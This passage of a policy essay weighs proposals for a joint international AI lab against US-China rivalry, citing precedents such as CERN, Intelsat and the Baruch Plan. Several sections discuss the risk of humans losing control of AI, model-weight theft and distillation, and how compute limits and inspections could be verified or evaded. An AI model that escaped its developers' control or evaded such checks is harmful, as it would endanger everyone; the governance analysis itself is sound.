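### Two rivals in a hurry

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, and each worries mainly about the other. This is close to the two-state case, where Snidal found that relative gains do most to prevent cooperation. But Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending and the wish for technological independence may soon challenge the assumption that nobody else can catch up. With several strong contenders, each would have less reason to focus on one rival's gains.

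The rivalry may also be less intense than Americans believe. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a Chinese race come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They also take Washington's decision to let China buy H200 chips as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Their paper appeared in October 2026, a month before the tighter chip rules.

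Countries' relative positions can also change faster in AI than in physics. Governments could take two decades to agree on building ITER without much harm to anyone's position. In AI, the leading country could lose its lead or double it during one year of talks. A government that expects to be further ahead next year has a reason to wait, and one that expects to fall behind may not trust any terms it can get now. Intelsat's founders reached agreement in about six months, but they were allies, and one of them had a near-monopoly on the technology.

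### A field that used to be open

Until recently AI researchers shared their work about as freely as physicists do. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that researchers in the United States and China collaborated on more AI publications between 2010 and 2021 than those in any other pair of countries. The number of these publications roughly quadrupled over that period, though it grew by only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021.

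These figures are evidence against the idea that AI is simply unlike physics, because the two countries cooperated in a field that many people already expected to be important. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, since writing a joint paper on a method is very different from training the strongest system. Developers also published less about their work as the technology began to make money. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety.

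AI research became more guarded as commercial use approached, as one would expect if low stakes make cooperation easier. Many Chinese companies still publish their models' files, perhaps because a company that is behind gives away less by publishing and gains users.

### A danger both sides share

Unlike colliders and fusion reactors, frontier AI may threaten its builders with a common disaster. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of an AI race. Two, falling behind a rival and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which would harm the winner of the race as much as the loser. As Lieshout's criticism of Grieco implies, a country may accept a deal that favours its rival if the alternative is worse for both.

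Some of the people closest to the technology take this danger seriously. Anthropic warned investors of "existential" risks in the prospectus for its share sale (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). But a shared danger motivates only governments that believe in it, and they don't all believe in it equally. Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. The trailing country therefore has less experience of the danger and more to lose from a halt.

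After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House and *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the agreement in similar terms. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other.

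Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work.

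Trump and Xi did not agree about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

### Agreeing to hold back and agreeing to build

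Bessent's remark makes sense because governments can agree on restraint without sharing their technology. They promise not to do certain things, such as letting a machine start a war. Governments that build together, by contrast, pool money, staff and knowledge, and each may gain new abilities. None of the agreements that the United States and China announced in September or November 2026 involves building a model together.

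High military stakes have not prevented rivals from agreeing on restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear testing during the Cold War, although neither would have shown the other how to make a bomb. Their difficulty was verifying compliance. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early in 1963 the gap between their positions on a complete ban could be summed up by the number of inspections each would accept per year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not tests underground.

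AI development is harder to monitor than most nuclear tests. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues warn that better software may also let developers build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. The stakes also make restraint difficult. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. They see no similar understanding on AI yet.

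American companies have started to discuss limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity for this, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

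In the exchange, competitors with a great deal of money at stake offered each other information, which would be surprising if the objection about stakes were right. However, they offered a measurement and kept the models to themselves. A limit on every developer would also leave the companies' relative positions roughly unchanged, provided that Chinese companies accepted it too.

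## What would this mean for a joint AI lab?

Governments and companies would rather keep their best models to themselves, and designs for a joint AI lab differ mainly in how they deal with this. The lab might do only safety research, admit only allies, or bring together countries that have no frontier models to protect. The most ambitious plans would forbid anyone to build frontier models elsewhere. No government has tried any of these designs, so the case for each rests on precedents from other fields and on what members would gain or lose.

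### A lab for safety research only

A joint AI lab should be easiest to agree on if it builds nothing its members would want to own. CERN is the obvious precedent, because its founders looked for research that governments would not want to guard. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* treats safety research as a public good, which companies tend to underfund because others benefit without paying. Its proposed AI Safety Project would publish its safety findings. Members could own the project's other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give governments a commercial reason to join.

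The lab's researchers would need strong models to study, however, and companies would be reluctant to lend them. A researcher with access might copy a model's files, distil the model or work out how the company built it. Chatham House adds that a lab that was "behind the curve" might struggle to recruit good people.

The usual reply is that researchers can design and run tests without a model's files, through the kind of remote connection that customers use. People who study what happens inside a model do need its files, but not necessarily those of the newest model. Companies have also accepted testing by governments they trust. In 2024, American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

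This reply works better among allies than among rivals. A competitor needs only remote access to a model to distill it, and some dangers may appear only in the newest models. A lab that included China would probably have to work on older models or openly published ones. Many Chinese companies publish their models, so there would be plenty to study, but governments worry most about other models.

Even safety research can be harmful to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four kinds of safety work for four dangers. The work might make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. One example of the first danger is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common method that developers use to make models behave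 better but that also makes them more useful.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger for rivals | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Develop the methods openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Governments push rules that favour their own companies | Keep to matters that all sides already understand |
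| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Members use it to build stronger or harmful systems, or tamper with it | Restrict how members use it |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Tests reveal national weaknesses, and methods for drawing out a model's best performance also help to improve it | Test less sensitive things, such as false or biased answers |

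Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the other two. They base this ranking on reasoning about each kind of work, since there are few cases to learn from.

This complicates the idea of a CERN for safety. The part of the plan most like CERN, a shared computing cluster, is in one of the two categories that are harder to share. The safety work that rivals can share most easily, such as agreeing on protocols, hardly needs a lab because governments can do it in a committee, although researchers might want a shared data centre to test ways of verifying agreements.

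Rivals have shared safety technology even when the military stakes were very high. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from preventing an accidental war, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method is harder to separate from the model it protects, because developers often build it in through training. But scientists already share a good deal of AI safety research. Since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

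### An allied consortium with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a consortium to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong but gives them so that people can judge the idea. The design follows Intelsat in dealing with American reluctance to give up a lead. The United States would keep most of the control, and its allies would get enough influence to make joining worthwhile.

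The consortium would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might discourage China from joining later as an ordinary member.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would receive another 10 percent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. A major decision, such as releasing a model's files, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

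The second condition would probably restrain the United States more than the first. To make a major decision, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block it, however few shares they held. The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States at all. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the remaining votes. The consortium could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52 percent.

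Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's files and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeded.

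A common objection is that the technology would leak. More countries would mean more staff, contractors and places to steal from, and Abdul Qadeer Khan needed only one careless supplier to get centrifuge designs. Forethought replied in 2025 that a small membership would reduce the risk, and that members who already share intelligence are experienced at keeping each other's secrets. Others could join later with less access. If the encrypted files were also divided among countries, a thief in one country would get nothing usable.

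Encryption does not prevent distillation, though. Under the proposal, countries outside the consortium that stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to its models, which is what they would need to copy them. Forethought would discourage this by also giving countries that kept the rules shares and letting them trade in AI products, while countries that broke the rules would lose that trade. This gives a country a reason not to cheat, but only if the consortium could detect cheating.

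The more serious difficulty is that the United States might not want to join, because its companies already have investors and foreign customers. Forethought suggests that the United States would gain foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips as well as money. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China instead. Such threats would be hard to believe from countries that depend on American military protection, but Forethought argues that the threats would not need to be very credible because the terms would require so little of the United States.

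Forethought also argued in 2025 that AI's enormous benefits could make agreement easier, since even a small fraction of them would be worth having. Under Grieco's formula, however, multiplying everyone's gains by the same factor leaves a country's decision unchanged. High stakes would encourage allies to join mainly by making exclusion worse. Forethought expects governments would be more likely to create a consortium if American leaders believed that AI was about to improve explosively, but it thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

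### A lab for countries that are behind

Countries with no frontier models have little to lose by sharing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but not enough to build frontier models alone. These countries can either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners could restrict or cut off, or use AI less and fall behind. By pooling money, computing power and researchers, they could build their own models.

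The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* makes a similar proposal for Europe. Its lab would start with the countries of the European Union and European Economic Area, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in tiers, with restricted access to sensitive technology. The lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years.

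CERN is a good precedent for both plans, because its founders were also trying to catch up with the United States. The French-led Ariane rocket is perhaps a closer one, because the technology was commercially valuable and the main competitors were outside the project.

The lab would probably fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues cite estimates from October 2025 that the United States had nearly 14 times as much AI computing power as the other six members of the G7 combined. They projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. According to a note to their projection, Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The dollar amount Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share sale was well over twice the euro amount the European lab would need for three years.

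Both groups reply that a lab does not need to match American spending, and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the best models with fewer resources. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks, because American agencies have accused it of distilling American models, and a lab that wanted to be independent could hardly rely on distillation. The Centre for Future Generations argues that research into reliability could shape the field for years, and that hospitals and manufacturers are reluctant to use AI they cannot trust. This is a better reply, since a lab could succeed with a more reliable model even if it was not the most capable.

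Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Their count includes people who have moved to American companies, whom the lab would have to attract back. They also argue that the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because members would gain skilled staff, data and computing centres.

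Such a lab would still depend on a rival for its chips because, as the memo acknowledges, getting enough computing power in practice means using American ones. The United States would then have to tolerate a competitor, which it did not do when it restricted how France and West Germany could use the Symphonie satellites.

### One lab for the whole world

The most ambitious joint lab would include rivals and prevent everyone else from competing. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries would both do best by jointly backing the world's best lab. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* and propose creating the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI.

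MAGIC's members would ban training runs outside MAGIC that used more than a set amount of computing power. Cloud companies, which already measure their customers' use, would have to refuse larger runs, and governments would check on each other. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and stop selling them to countries that refused to take part. The lab might be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models similar to existing ones and make them stronger only after showing that they were safe.

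If the ban worked, members would not have to fear that a partner was secretly getting ahead, and the lab could take its time because nobody could overtake it. But Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a ban based on computing power becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. By one estimate quoted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the cost of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. The plan also requires strict secrecy, even towards members. Many of them would pay for research they could not see, though members would receive safe results such as medical discoveries.

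Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this. The closest test is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, including uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

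The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. It refused to give up its veto and objected to letting an international authority inspect and manage its industry. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

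Each side's plan would have left the other vulnerable during the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and Americans would have known how to make them even afterwards. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its weapons before anyone could check that others were not making them. The Soviet Union could also tolerate having no agreement, because it was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. The two governments trusted each other so little that historians disagree about whether either would have accepted better terms.

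MAGIC faces the same problem of what to do first. The leading country would have to hand over its best models and stop building more before it could be sure that others had stopped. A trailing country would have to accept its position or trust the new lab to share the benefits. Washington and Beijing would probably both repeat the Soviet objections to inspection and to giving up the veto.

In other ways agreement might be easier now. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so the two countries would be making more equal concessions. Governments that believed AI might escape its owners' control, as atomic bombs could not, would also have a reason to stop developing it even if they did not trust each other. Neither government has shown that it believes this strongly enough to give up its own frontier models.

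### Building security before capability

Brundage tries to make this transition safer by changing the order of the work. In his plan, a small coalition of companies and countries would first design secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research and agree on conditions for building stronger systems. It would combine its computing power and technical secrets to build those systems only after completing these steps. Finally, it would distribute the benefits, for example by giving people access to weaker versions of the models.

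Working in stages would let members withhold their most valuable knowledge until they had built a place where nobody could steal it. ITER's members similarly agreed on a joint design before anyone had to commit to building the reactor. But companies would keep improving their own models during the first two stages, and by the third, one might be so far ahead that it no longer saw any reason to join.

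Brundage wants the project to be civilian, but he says military use is one of the hardest parts and he has no settled answer. Governments might limit military AI through separate agreements, or the project might include defensive military work and share the results widely. Countries could promise to keep military work out of the lab, but enforcing that promise would be harder. Allowing military work would bring each country's armed forces into a lab that was supposed to reduce suspicion.

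Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid something worse, such as nationalisation or regulation that would put them out of business. Countries might hope to reduce the threat from their rivals' military AI, which would make up a smaller share of the world's AI as the joint project grew. He concedes that there is little or no trust between the United States and China, and says the idea is far from ready for governments to adopt.

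Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, also treat security as a main concern. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they compare an international lab with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and consider how to prevent leaks and respond to global threats from AI. They base their model for running such a lab on biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. These are a useful precedent for containing something dangerous, but national governments run most of them, so they offer little evidence about whether rivals could run a lab together.

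### Doing without a joint lab

Governments could instead agree on red lines that no developer may cross and have inspectors check compliance. Nobody would have to hand over a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a body that would set standards and might inspect large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Creating such a body might be easier than merging competing companies.

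The precedents for inspection are mixed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but negotiators never agreed on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments worry that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will learn too much. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that automatic monitoring could check large training runs without revealing their contents. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share this kind of verification research. Governments could encourage others to join by refusing to import AI from countries that had not passed inspection, just as they already keep out flights from countries whose aviation safety is not certified.

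An inspectorate would not change who gets the profits and military advantages. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading the profits by letting people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies. Foreign rivals could buy shares too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Companies could also place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promise.

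Letting foreigners invest in an AI company would give them a stake in its success without giving them its secrets. It would also avoid having to secure an international project, which Bostrom thinks would be particularly difficult with staff from nearly 200 countries. He describes the proposal as close to the present arrangement, and Anthropic's share sale has since made one of the leading developers easier to invest in. Intelsat's members also shared profits in proportion to their investment, though they shared technical information as well.

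But a rival government has reason to doubt that it could keep its shares in a crisis. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. The United States already reviews foreign investments that might affect its security, and it would probably not let China buy a fifth of its leading AI company. Bostrom also accepts that the host government might restrict sales of the best systems, so foreign shareholders could receive dividends while their countries fell behind militarily. The plan therefore works better when the advantage at stake is commercial rather than military. Unlike the other plans, it lets ordinary investors begin without a treaty.

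### Can governments change the stakes?

Agreeing on how to share something is easier before anyone knows who will own it. ITER's members promised each other commercial licences for inventions that did not yet exist. Intelsat's founders signed interim terms while the technology was new and left the hardest questions for later. Forethought copies this approach in its proposed consortium, whose terms would last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first.

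It is late to agree on how to share today's models, which already have owners, customers and shareholders. Governments could still agree on how to share systems that nobody has built, but the leading country would have to keep its promise after building them. In 1964 the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up little by promising its allies more power later. If American leaders expect AI to widen their lead, the same promise would mean giving up more and would be harder to believe. Shared shutdown switches and divided files are meant to solve this problem. They might delay a country that wanted to take over, but the United States would still have half of the data centres and many of the engineers, and could try to train another model.

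Partitioning the work could reduce what members have to reveal. Brundage suggests that companies might share a site, its power supply and its guards but keep separate chips, much as Britain and France share a building at Valduc but keep their experiments apart. Abecassis and colleagues would have members share the first and most expensive stage of training, then let each country's companies adapt the model to their own purposes. Members would then have less reason to quarrel over products, but each would still have the shared model, which contains most of the value. This kind of partitioning suits countries that are happy for all their partners to have a strong model, and the United States and China are unlikely to be among them.

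Governments could also make it harder for countries to develop AI alone. Under the Future of Life Institute's plan, only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips for large amounts of computing power. Chip controls could lead many countries to accept terms they would otherwise refuse, but they would not bind the United States unless it chose to restrict itself. China is developing its own chips so that other countries cannot use its chip supply as leverage.

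If governments banned frontier training outside a single lab, they would have more to fight over inside it. Several companies can now build frontier models, so losing influence over one of them is not a disaster. With only one lab, the countries that controlled its votes, staff and buildings would control the most powerful AI in the world. Europe and Japan fought over ITER's site even though the winner stood to gain mainly jobs and prestige.
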